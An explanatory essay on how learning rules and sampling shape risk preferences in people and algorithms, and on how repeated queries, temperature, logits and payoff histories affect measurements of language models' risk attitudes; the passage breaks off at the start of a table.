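The solution is about $67. The learner still values the flip at $67 however much experience it gets, because further payoffs confirm the estimate. Beggs shows that for a large class of such rules, learners reach values that are generalised certainty equivalents, most of which do not come from expected utility. This example corresponds to disappointment aversion, a theory the economist Faruk Gul published in 1991. Expected utility is a special case in which the learner compares the utility of each payoff with the utility of V and weights gains and losses equally.

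This learner also reproduces the human choices between $3,000 and $4,000 that Perepelitsa's learner, with linear utility, cannot. With losses counting double, its value for an 80% chance of $4,000 settles at about $2,667, so it prefers a sure $3,000. Its value for a 20% chance of $4,000 settles at about $444, and for a 25% chance of $3,000 at about $429, so it prefers the chance of $4,000. The learner has unlimited memory, though these choices could be mistaken for the effect of a short one. Contrary to prospect theory, it is risk averse for losses too, valuing a coin flip between losing $200 and losing nothing at about −$133.

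There is some evidence that brains learn this way. Beggs cites Niv and colleagues (2012), who found that a model with unequal weights fitted brain-imaging data better than one with equal weights.

### An algorithm that avoids risk with its whole history in memory

Haupt and Narayanan found that the ε-greedy algorithm settles on a sure payoff of 0 over a fair bet of 1 or −1, although it weights all its past payoffs equally, however old. An expected-utility chooser with linear utility would be indifferent between the two options.

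Their proof tracks the running total of the bet's payoffs. While the total is above zero, the bet has the better average and the algorithm takes it almost every round, so the total changes quickly and soon falls to zero or below. A fair random walk stays above zero for n steps with a probability of about 1/√(πn), which is under 6% for 100 steps. While the total is negative, the algorithm takes the bet only when a random pick selects it, so the total hardly moves and stays negative for a very long time. As random picks become rarer, the share of time the total spends below zero approaches 100%.

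The theorem requires the rate of random picks to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the algorithm tries every option infinitely often. A rate of 1/t in round t meets both conditions. It also requires one of the best options to pay a fixed amount, and the others to have symmetric payoffs. In simulations that relaxed these assumptions, Haupt and Narayanan found that the algorithm still preferred the less variable option, but no longer always chose that option if every good option was risky. Continued random picking weakens this preference but does not remove it. If one round in ten stays random, the same random-walk reasoning implies that the algorithm takes the fair bet in about 22% of rounds.

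If one option has a strictly higher expected value, the algorithm's chance of choosing anything else shrinks towards zero, so in the limit its risk aversion affects only choices between options with equal expected value. But this can be slow. In one simulation, the risky option paid anything between −1 and 1.2 with equal likelihood, for an expected value of 0.1, and the algorithm still neglected it for a long time in favour of a sure 0. Haupt and Narayanan worry about lenders that use such algorithms. Such a lender could keep refusing loans to a group of applicants with more variable credit histories, even if its members were slightly more likely to repay.

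Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections. One gives more weight to payoffs from options that the algorithm was unlikely to pick, by dividing each payoff by the square root of the probability of picking that option. A payoff that the algorithm had a 4% chance of collecting is then multiplied by five. The bet's total moves rarely but in large steps when the bet is out of favour, and often but in small steps when it is in favour. These effects cancel, so the total spends about half its time on each side of zero. Dividing by the probability itself would remove the statistical bias from the estimates, but in simulations it made the algorithm risk seeking. The correction also needs plenty of random picks, at a rate that shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. It stopped working in a simulation with a third option.

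The other correction is optimism. The algorithm adds a bonus to each option's average:

bonus = ρ × √(log t / N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is how many times the algorithm has tried the option, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. If the algorithm stops choosing an option after bad luck, the bonus slowly grows until the algorithm tries the option again. Haupt and Narayanan show that this makes the algorithm choose options with the same expected value equally often, however many there are, provided ρ is large enough. In their simulations, a ρ of 2 was large enough and 0.02 was not.

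### Learners that pick the best sample average

The algorithm has trouble because its choices determine what it learns. A simpler procedure separates learning from choosing. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) describes someone new to a town who drives each possible route to work once, or several times, and then permanently adopts the one that was best on average. The paper is mainly about games, where each player's results depend on what the others do, but the procedure also applies to a choice between gambles. The learner draws K payoffs from each option, picks the option with the higher average and breaks ties at random.

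With enough draws, this learner always picks the gamble with the higher expected value, so it ends up more consistent than Perepelitsa's. With few draws, it can get a choice badly wrong. For example, it might face a choice between a sure $0 and a gamble that pays $1 with 90% probability and loses $10 with 10% probability. The gamble's expected value is −$0.10, so a risk-neutral chooser should turn it down.

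| Draws from the gamble | Chance that the learner takes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 12 | 66% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |

After one draw from each option, the learner takes the gamble unless it saw the loss. It would do the same if the possible loss were $10 million, because only the order of the payoffs matters with a single draw. With up to ten draws, one loss outweighs all the gains, so the learner takes the gamble only if it has seen no loss, which becomes less likely with every draw. With twelve draws, one loss and eleven gains leave a profit of $1, so the learner takes the gamble if it has seen at most one loss, and the chance that it gambles jumps to 66%. The gamble's slight disadvantage shows reliably only with hundreds of draws. As with Perepelitsa's rule, a little more information can move the learner away from expected utility.

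In small samples, this learner behaves as if rare events were less likely than they are. Prospect theory describes people as giving rare events more weight than their probability warrants. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas, the 10% chance of loss is weighted as 17%. Together with loss aversion, this would make a person willing to pay about 97 cents to avoid a gamble with an expected loss of 10 cents.

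The error shrinks much more slowly if the learner has less information about options that are seldom chosen, as when a traveller finds fewer reviews of an unpopular hotel than of a popular one. Danenberg and Spiegler (2025), in *A Representative-Sampling Model of Stochastic Choice*, assume that the number of observations of each option is proportional to how often people choose it. Each observation contains normally distributed noise, and in their example one option is better by one standard deviation of that noise. With 30 observations, the learner picks the better option 99.7% of the time if they are split evenly, but only 92.5% of the time if they are split by popularity. With 400 observations split by popularity, it would still be wrong in more than 1% of choices, whereas with an even split it would almost never be wrong. The learner has few observations of the worse option, so their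 average is unreliable and sometimes too high.

### How people choose when they learn from experience

People, too, seem to underweight rare events when they have to discover the odds for themselves. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested six choices on 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half the students read a description of the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each click drew a payoff from one of the options, and the students could click as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money, at two cents a point. In each group, 25 students faced each choice.

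| Option with the higher expected value | Alternative | Chose the first option after a description | Chose it after experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
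| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction that underweighting rare events would produce. Every difference was statistically significant except the one in the second row. The first two rows are scaled-down versions of the choices between $3,000 and $4,000. After a description, most students made the familiar pair of choices that violates independence. The majorities were reversed in both rows after experience, which violates independence in the opposite direction, although the second majority was only 14 students out of 25.

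Small samples explain a good part of this. The median student drew 15 times from the two options combined. In such a sample, a low-probability event is more likely to appear too rarely than too often. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option in which some event has a 10% chance. About 285 of them would see the event exactly twice, which is the expected number, while 323 would see it more often and 392 would see it once or never. In the experiment, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Of the 25 students who could win 32 points with a probability of 10%, 18 never saw the prize. What students saw also affected what they chose. Across the problems with a rare gain, they picked the option containing it 23% of the time if it had appeared too rarely, and 58% of the time otherwise.

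*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, later confirmed the gap but found a smaller one. It pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Choices after description and after experience differed by an average of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe. When both were risky, it was much smaller, and nearly absent on one measure. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the mix of problems, and the 2004 study's 36 points came from a small set in which most problems included a sure option.

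The participants in these experiments behaved roughly as Osborne and Rubinstein's procedure would suggest. They drew a median of 20 times, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible payoff. They chose the option with the better sample average 89% of the time when they had missed a payoff, but only 66% of the time when they had seen them all. People may stop so early because small samples exaggerate the differences between options. The typical gap between the two sample averages was 40%, compared with 19% between the expected values that the other group read about, so the choice may have felt easier than it was.

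### Whether sampling error is the whole explanation

If unrepresentative samples were the only cause of the gap, it would disappear when people saw samples that matched the true probabilities. When Rakow and colleagues showed one group descriptions of the exact frequencies another group had sampled, the gap shrank to 4.8 points. Ungemach and colleagues instead had everyone draw a fixed number of payoffs that matched the stated probabilities exactly, and still found gaps of 18.7 and 22.7 points. Wulff and colleagues calculated an average gap of 14.8 points across the studies that reduced or removed sampling error.

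None of these methods is ideal. Describing someone's sample can produce a trivial choice, such as 3 for sure against 0 for sure, if the person never saw the large prize. Forcing people to draw a fixed number of times changes how they search. Wulff and colleagues therefore searched their own data for cases in which a freely drawn sample happened to come within 10% of the true probabilities, and found 3,681, about 9% of the total. A gap remained in these cases, and it appeared in five of the six problems with enough cases to examine separately. They conclude that sampling error is the largest cause of the gap but not the only one.

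A short memory might be another cause, since the last few draws are unlikely to include rare events. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half only 59%. Wulff and colleagues confirmed this recency effect in studies where people decided when to stop. But they found no recency effect when the experimenter fixed the number of draws, even though those samples were usually longer and should have strained memory more. This counts against treating people as learners with a small k. People might stop drawing once the latest draws favour one option clearly enough, which would make recent draws predict the choice even if people forgot nothing.

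It is also unclear whether people underweight the rare events they do see. Researchers can fit prospect theory's weighting function to the frequencies in a person's own sample instead of the true probabilities. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found that people gave rare events too little weight and 14 found too much. The studies used different sampling procedures and different methods of estimating the weights, and even choices from descriptions do not always produce the same weighting curve.

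## What repeated queries to a language model measure

A person who learns from experience sees payoffs before choosing. A language model that answers the same question about two described gambles 50 times usually sees none, because the experimenter never plays the gambles out. It is still tempting to apply Perepelitsa's result to the model's answers, with an argument like this:

1. A learner's choice frequencies approach expected utility as its horizon grows.
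2. Asking a language model the same question more often lengthens its horizon.
3. Many queries therefore reveal expected utility, and few queries reveal something like prospect theory.

In this argument, the learner's "horizon" is the number of payoffs that inform each choice, while the language model's "horizon" is the number of choices that an observer counts. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the abstract of Perepelitsa's first paper contains the phrase "large learning period k", which sounds like a long series of trials, but k is the learner's memory span.

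Three quantities need separate names:

| Quantity | What it counts | Effect of increasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory span (k) | recent payoffs that a learner uses for its next choice | changes how the learner chooses |
| History length (h) | past outcomes in a language model's prompt | may change how the model chooses |
| Number of queries (N) | times an observer asks the same question from a fresh start | makes the estimate of the choice probability more precise |

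When each query starts a new conversation, the share of answers that pick a given option approaches the model's fixed probability of choosing it as the number of queries, N, grows. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) states this result formally for independent runs with the same prompt and settings. The result holds even if the model writes different text before each answer, because the choice probability is then an average over all the text the model might write.

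That probability may fit expected utility, prospect theory or neither. Suppose a model must choose between a sure $7 and a 5% chance of $100, and picks the gamble 60% of the time. An expected-utility chooser with linear utility would take the $7, while the 1992 prospect-theory formulas value the gamble at about $10. Most of ten answers could easily be the $7, but most of a thousand would almost certainly be the gamble. More queries would therefore make the model's majority choice more likely to match prospect theory, which is the opposite of what the argument implies.

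A choice probability also applies only to one exact prompt. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gave six models a two-player game in which, at one set of prizes, the player's two actions were interchangeable. Gemma 4 31B, reasoning before it answered, chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies. Each action was listed first in half the prompts, so each action's pooled share was exactly 50%. The order of the options predicted every choice, although the pooled share alone would suggest that the model chose at random. The other five models behaved almost the same way.

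### Asking again in the same conversation

When the observer repeats a question within one conversation, the earlier answers stay in the prompt and can affect later ones. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models by asking each question 30 times in fresh conversations and 30 times in a row in a single conversation. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o answered 7 in about 70% of the fresh conversations, but within one conversation it gave each digit about 10% of the time. Across all questions asking for a random choice, the share of GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 77% in fresh conversations to 29% within one conversation. For questions about its preferences, the share fell only from 89% to 68%.

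Foster found a similar effect in newer models. Each model had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, ten times in a row, with a list of its earlier choices in the prompt. When the probabilities were equal, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, although independent draws would produce a switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws.

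Neither experiment used gambles, but the same tendency could distort a measurement of risk attitude. A model that takes a sure $100 over a coin flip in 90% of fresh conversations might alternate between them in one long conversation, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it was indifferent. Such a conversation has no fixed choice probability to estimate. The model's past choices also contain no information about what the gambles pay, so a longer record of them does not extend its memory of payoffs.

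If the experimenter instead plays out each choice and reports the payoff before asking again, the number of payoffs grows with the number of choices. The experimenter then cannot tell whether a drift in the answers comes from the payoffs or from a tendency to vary the answers.

### Three ways to give a model experience

The simplest way to separate the two is to write past outcomes into the prompt and give the model that prompt many times, starting fresh each time. The experimenter can then change the history length h while keeping N fixed. A model that sees 50 outcomes has some choice probability for that history, and asking 1,000 times instead of 100 only measures that probability more precisely. The history length sets only an upper limit on how many outcomes the model uses. A model with 50 outcomes in its prompt might respond only to the last one, like a learner with k = 1, or might average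 them all.

A model might also simulate experience while it reasons. Perepelitsa suggests that a person who faces a choice only once might run a quick mental "simulation" of the learning process and arrive at the same choice probabilities. With k = 1, the person might even treat other people's single experiences as their own. A language model could similarly imagine a series of payoffs in the text it writes before answering. The relevant number would then be how many payoffs it imagined in each reply. If it imagined 20 each time, 50 replies would contain 50 choices based on 20 payoffs each, and asking more often would not change the 20.

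Models might not simulate payoffs well. In Foster's task with stated probabilities, when Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 27B reasoned first, they picked the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies with unequal probabilities. If they drew imaginary payoffs the same way, they would never draw a prize with a 10% chance. Access to a random number generator cut Gemma 4's average error from 17.6 percentage points to 0.9, so a model with such a tool could in principle give itself representative experience.

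Models may also not need to imagine payoffs. Foster read a sample of the reasoning in the two-player game, and in all 16 of Gemma 4's replies the model calculated the theoretically correct mixture of actions, then justified choosing only one of them. A model that can do this can also calculate a gamble's expected value by multiplying payoffs by probabilities, without any simulation.

A model could gain real experience during training if developers let it choose between gambles, gave it reward points and adjusted its weights after each payoff. With more training, its later choices would draw on more payoffs and might approach expected utility, depending on the training method. The ε-greedy algorithm stays averse to a fair bet even after unlimited experience, and Beggs's learners that count losses double settle permanently below the expected value. Once training stops, the weights no longer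 change, and further queries again measure a fixed choice probability.

### What too few queries do

Estimates from few queries are unreliable. The standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true choice probability p, is √(p(1 − p)/N) for N queries. For p = 50%, this is 16 percentage points with ten queries and 7 points with 50. The table also gives the chance of misidentifying the model's most likely choice when the true probability of that choice is 60%.

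| Number of queries | Standard error at 50% | Wrong option has the majority | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 17% | 20% |
| 30 | 9 points | 10% | 8% |
| 50 | 7 points | 6% | 4% |
| 100 | 5 points | 2% | 1% |

These errors can create apparent violations of expected utility. Suppose a model faces the two pairs of options that test the independence condition, and in each pair it picks the option that agrees with independence 60% of the time. If an observer asks about each pair ten times, there is a 21% chance that most answers will favour that option in one pair and the other option in the other pair, which looks like a violation of independence. With 50 queries per pair, the chance is still 10%. But half of these false violations go in the opposite direction to the usual human one. Sampling error scatters results around the true choice probabilities and does not systematically push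 them towards prospect theory. Randomness in the model's choices can produce patterns that resemble prospect theory in other ways, but asking more often does not remove that randomness.

Detecting small effects takes far more queries. The learner with k = 1 picks a sure $100 over the coin flip 52.9% of the time. An observer needs about 2,270 independent queries to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a language model with this choice probability from one at 50%, using a standard test at the 5% level. An experiment with 50 queries per question would almost never detect a distortion as small as the one in Perepelitsa's example.

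Fewer queries are enough when a model nearly always gives the same answer. If it picks one option 95% of the time, ten queries will practically never produce a majority for the other. Sun and colleagues found that repeated answers from most of their models clustered tightly. In Foster's game, all six models chose the same action at least 95% of the time when they reasoned and the prize for that action was large. In such cases, the wording of the question and the order of the options are likely to matter more than the number of repetitions. Foster accordingly spread the queries across 12 versions of each prompt, with 40 replies per version for three models and 10 for the others. For a choice rate near 50% on a single decision problem, the 95% margin of error was about 4.5 percentage points for the first three models and 9 for the others.

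### Reading the probabilities instead of counting answers

Some systems let researchers see the probability of each possible token without estimating it from a count. If a model always answers with one token, a single query gives the exact choice probability. When the model writes other text first, Sun and Zhang record the probabilities at the point where the answer becomes clear and average them over several runs.

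The average probability of a choice across runs provably approaches the same value as the choice frequency when the temperature is 1 and the software can draw from every token in the vocabulary. The average also varies less, because the outcome of each run depends on both the text before the answer and the final random draw, and using the probabilities removes the variation from the draw.

Sun and Zhang tested the method by asking GPT-4o to choose between two brands of diaper, or neither, at 16 different prices, running each prompt 1,000 times. Counting answers instead would have needed about 24 times as many runs to estimate a brand's share with the same accuracy, and up to 20 times as many to estimate how strongly the model responded to price. In a later test with GPT-5.2, counting would have needed about six times as many runs. The method saves fewer runs when a model's reasoning has already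 determined its answer, because the probability of that answer is then already close to 100%.

### Temperature

When only two answer tokens are possible, the odds of one are its probability divided by the other's. Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises these odds to the power 1/T. A model that picks a sure amount 70% of the time at temperature 1 has odds of 7 to 3. At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared, to 49 to 9, and the model picks the sure amount 84% of the time. At temperature 2 the odds fall to √7 to √3, and it picks the sure amount 60% of the time.

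The modal choice is the same at all three temperatures, because odds above one stay above one. The certainty equivalent also stays the same, as long as the model answers with a single token and researchers define the certainty equivalent as the amount at which it picks each option half the time. Temperature changes how abruptly the answers shift around that amount. Lowering it makes a model's answers look more decisive, but does not bring its preferences any closer to expected utility.

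At a temperature of zero, the choice frequency does not show how strong a preference is. Sun and Zhang give the example of a price cut that raises the probability of choosing a brand from 49% to 51%. The model's answer switches to that brand although the probabilities have hardly changed, whereas a cut that raises the probability from 1% to 49% leaves the answer the same.

When a model reasons in writing before it chooses, changing the temperature can change its modal choice. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model starts its reasoning by discussing safety 60% of the time, and then picks the sure amount with probability 70%. Otherwise it starts by discussing the large prize, and then picks the sure amount with probability 10%. Overall, it takes the sure amount 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46% of the time, so its modal choice is the gamble. At temperature 0.5, the chance of starting with safety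 rises to 69%, and the two chances of then taking the sure amount become 84% and 1%. The model now takes the sure amount 59% of the time, so that becomes its modal choice. The reversal occurs because a lower temperature increases the probability of the most likely opening as well as the most likely answer after each opening, and the most likely opening may not lead to the answer that was most common overall.

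Another setting, top-p, can remove an option completely. It restricts the draw to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 95%, a model that assigns 97% to one answer and 3% to the other will never produce the second, however many times it is queried. Foster avoided this for the models run on local hardware by setting the threshold to 100%.

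*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports that as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, GPT-4o picked the gamble with the highest expected utility less often and came closer to picking all the options equally often. A Claude model showed no clear trend between 0 and 1, but its experiment was too small to detect even a trend as steep as GPT-4o's. According to the paper, temperature does not work the same way at different providers, so two models at temperature 1 are not necessarily equally random.

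### Measuring risk aversion from logits

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) treats logits as utilities. When a model must answer with a single token, it picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's logit and T is the temperature. The paper shows that this is equivalent to adding random noise to every logit, in proportion to the temperature, and then taking the option with the highest total, provided the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution.

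Economists have used this model of choice for people since Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s, but they have to infer utilities from people's choices. With an open-weight language model, whose internal values anyone can inspect, researchers can read the logits directly. A logit can also depend on whether an option is labeled "A" or where it appears in the list, so Buchanan and Foster tested whether the logits behave like preferences before interpreting them as preferences.

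They asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return, between 2% and 18% a year, and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies, between 10% and 55%. They assumed that a model values a portfolio by this formula:

V = μ − b × (μ² + σ²)

μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and b is the risk-aversion coefficient. This is expected utility with the utility function u(x) = x − bx². A model with b = 0 chooses only by expected return, and one with a larger b gives up more return to avoid risk.

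For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. The riskier portfolio's expected return is 4 points higher, but its μ² + σ² is 1,000 instead of 136. A model is indifferent between them if b = 4/864, or about 0.0046. It prefers the riskier portfolio if b is smaller and the safer one if b is larger.

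For seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the logits of "A" and "B" once for each prompt. They then swapped the two portfolios and read the logits again. Half the difference between the two gaps removes any constant preference for the first position. They fitted the corrected gaps from 680 pairs of portfolios to the equation:

logit gap = κ × (difference in μ − b × difference in μ² + σ²)

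The factor κ is the model's decisiveness, or how strongly a difference in value affects its logits. The coefficient b comes from comparing the gap's response to risk with its response to return, so it does not depend on κ or the temperature. This method needs no repeated queries, because the logits for a given prompt contain no sampling error.

For five closed models, Buchanan and Foster used repeated answers instead. They asked about 400 pairs of portfolios in both orders, with 20 queries per question at temperature 1, each in a separate session. They then chose the values of b and κ that made the observed answers most likely. With 20 answers to a question, the share that pick a given option has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, but the estimate combines hundreds of questions. Buchanan and Foster point out that questions near indifference are the most informative. Other things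 being equal, one answer to a question on which the model picks each option half the time gives about as much information as five answers to a question on which it picks the same option 95% of the time.

All twelve models were risk averse. The last two columns of the table give the consistency test results, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Risk-aversion coefficient | Decisiveness | Treats identical portfolios equally | Ignores an inferior third portfolio |
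|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.003 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 1.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
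| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Decisiveness varies much more across models than risk aversion does, and it strongly affects choice frequencies. Llama 3.1 8B has one of the highest risk-aversion coefficients, but its fitted values imply that it would pick the safer portfolio in the example only about 54% of the time. An observer with 50 answers might conclude that it is indifferent between the portfolios. Two models with the same risk-aversion coefficient can also have very different choice frequencies.

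These estimates cannot distinguish expected utility from prospect theory, because Buchanan and Foster assumed expected utility to calculate them. The prompts did not state the probabilities of particular payoffs, so they could not show whether the models overweight small probabilities. Another known weakness is that the quadratic formula makes utility fall once returns are high enough. For Ministral 3 8B, this happens above a return of about 44%, well within the range of its riskier portfolios.

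### Where the preferences were unstable

The models passed the tests that concerned the portfolios themselves. All of them favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. Their preferences were rarely circular, although Claude Haiku 4.5's were in about one in seven of the tested chains.

The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster changed details that should not affect the choice. Given two identical portfolios, most models strongly favoured one position. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both changed the odds between the original two. Gemma 4's average score of 0.12 on that test corresponds to a change that would turn an even split into 94% to 6%.

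Buchanan and Foster's further tests on the open-weight models do not support their claim that the position effect appears only between identical portfolios and so has no economic consequence. Position never decided the choice when one portfolio was plainly better. But when a higher return came with higher risk, the models picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time, so the order of the options decided which portfolio they chose. The figure rose to 42% for portfolios of equal estimated value, which are also the questions that contribute most to a measurement of risk attitude.

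The wording of the prompt changed the measured risk aversion of some models a good deal. A more compact version lowered Llama 3.1 8B's risk-aversion coefficient from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which moved it from among the most risk-averse models to almost risk neutral. Gemma 4's coefficient stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three versions of the prompt. A thousand more queries with the original wording would have given a more precise coefficient for Llama, but would not have shown that it depended on the wording.

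Buchanan and Foster also let four models explain their reasoning before answering. All four became more decisive, but their risk-aversion coefficients moved in different directions. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050, while Gemma 2 9B's rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097. Reasoning also strengthened the position effect in all four models. Llama's preference for the first position was enough to turn an even split into 54% to 46% without reasoning, and 93% to 7% with it. A risk attitude measured from single-token answers may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's choices after reasoning.

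### Training a model towards a chosen risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster then changed Llama 3.1 8B's risk attitude by fine-tuning it, or training the existing model further. They picked a target coefficient, calculated the logit gap it implied for each pair of portfolios, and adjusted the model's weights to bring its actual gap closer to the implied one. Additional training terms penalised a preference for either position and any change caused by an inferior third option.

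Buchanan and Foster trained one version towards a coefficient of 0.0001, which is nearly risk neutral, and another towards 0.0045. On portfolios held out of training, the two versions had coefficients of 0.000087 and 0.004560. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their reported standard errors, the targets are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors away. The differences are still small in practice, at 13% and 1% of the targets. Both versions also treated identical portfolios almost equally, with scores of 0.99.

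The experiment shows that researchers can deliberately change a model's risk attitude by changing its weights, at least for this kind of portfolio question. It does not show what a model would learn from payoffs, because the training used target odds calculated from a utility function and the model never received the outcome of a gamble.

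## Language models choosing from a history of outcomes

Experimenters have shown language models past payoffs in two ways. Some ask the model to choose many times and tell it the payoffs after each round. Others put a finished record of payoffs in the prompt and ask for one choice.

### A hundred rounds with feedback

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) ran the first kind of experiment on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two inexpensive models that are now several generations old. Each run consisted of 100 choices between the same two options. They did not tell the model what the options paid, but after every round they reported what its choice paid and what the other option would have paid. In the "chat" version, earlier rounds were earlier messages in the conversation. In the "full history" version, every new prompt listed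 all previous choices and payoffs. There were 40 runs for each combination of model, version and task, and 110 people each did one of the tasks.

The table gives the share of rounds in which they chose option B, which has the higher expected value in every row except the first.

| Option A | Option B | Gemini, full history | Gemini, chat | GPT, full history | GPT, chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
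| 0 for sure | 90% chance of 1, 10% chance of losing 10 | 74% | 85% | 90% | 82% | 71% |
| 0 for sure | 90% chance of losing 1, 10% chance of 10 | 16% | 14% | 33% | 49% | 28% |
| 50% chance of 6 | 50% chance of 8, paying in the same rounds as A | 96% | 67% | 77% | 59% | 91% |
| 50% chance of 6 | 50% chance of 9, paying when A does not | 61% | 50% | 53% | 51% | 65% |

The first row shows the gamble from the example of Osborne and Rubinstein's learner. A learner that looks only at the last payoff takes it 90% of the time, and so does GPT-4o mini with the full history in its prompt. A learner that averaged every payoff so far would take it in about half of the 100 rounds. Someone who followed the 1992 formulas of prospect theory would refuse it.

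Horowitz and Plonsky compared the choices of the models and of people with those of simple artificial players. One player always picks the option that paid more in the last round. Averaged over the four tasks, the two models matched this player in 78% to 91% of their choices, and people matched it in 67%. Another player picks the option with the better average over all previous rounds. The models matched this player in only 51% to 67% of their choices, although they could have worked out the averages from the full history in the prompt.

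Part of the match with the last-round player is coincidence. In the first task, two independent choosers who each take the gamble 90% of the time would agree in 82% of rounds. GPT-4o mini with the full history agreed with the last-round player in 98%, so it was following the last payoff. People agreed in 67% of rounds, which is what coincidence alone would produce given how often they took the gamble. The fourth task is the clearest test because each option does better in half the rounds, so coincidence alone would produce 50% agreement. There the models matched the last-round player in 87% to 100% of choices, and people did in 58%.

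The models' reaction to rare events was just as brief. After the loss of 10, they mostly avoided the gamble for one round, and by the next they chose almost as if the loss had never happened. People reacted least about three rounds after a rare event, then became more sensitive to it again. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people looking for patterns in the sequence.

GPT-4o mini's 49% in the second task may reflect a switching rule rather than indifference. In the chat version, 92% of its choices in this task matched the rule of repeating a choice after a positive payoff and switching otherwise. Since the sure option pays 0 and the gamble usually loses 1, a player following this rule switches nearly every round and takes the gamble about 53% of the time. The tendency to vary answers within a conversation, which Foster found in newer models, could produce the same pattern without any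 response to payoffs.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, when given the full history, is a partial exception to the short memory. In the third task, both options pay nothing in half the rounds, and after such a round the latest payoffs give no reason to prefer either. The model still chose the better option 96% of the time, so it must have used something from earlier rounds, though this could have been its own previous choice rather than the payoffs.

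A model given the full history in its prompt therefore may not use it, and its effective memory can be close to a single round. But the experimenters required a one-character answer, so the models could not write out a calculation. The setting also differs from Perepelitsa's, where the learner knows the expected utilities and sees only the payoff of the gamble it chose.

Other models behaved differently when they received feedback. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits* tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers* tested GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models on decks of cards.

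In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose between two gambles that gave rewards equally often, and they turned a slight initial preference for one position into a fixed habit. In most settings they scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on an index of rigidity, close to its maximum. A chooser that followed the last reward would have switched far more often. Someone who saw only how often each gamble was chosen could mistake this habit for a preference between the gambles.

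In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models drew from card decks that gave a reward on every draw and sometimes imposed a penalty. The models learned to favour the better decks faster than people did, which would be difficult if they forgot each penalty after one round. Some models preferred a good deck with rare penalties, and others preferred a good deck with smaller, more frequent ones.

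### Histories compared with descriptions

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, used the second design, with finished records in the prompt. They gave 20 models the same gambles both as a description of the payoffs and probabilities and as a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs of each option. They also collected choices from 360 people in the United States.

The experiment used three pairs of options, each with a gain version and a loss version. Ge and colleagues generated four histories of each length by random draws, so the frequencies of outcomes can differ from their probabilities. Because of this sampling error, the option with the lower expected value can have the higher average. The last two columns give the chance of this, assuming independent draws for the two options.

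| Option A | Option B | Expected values | Misleading history, h = 20 | Misleading history, h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
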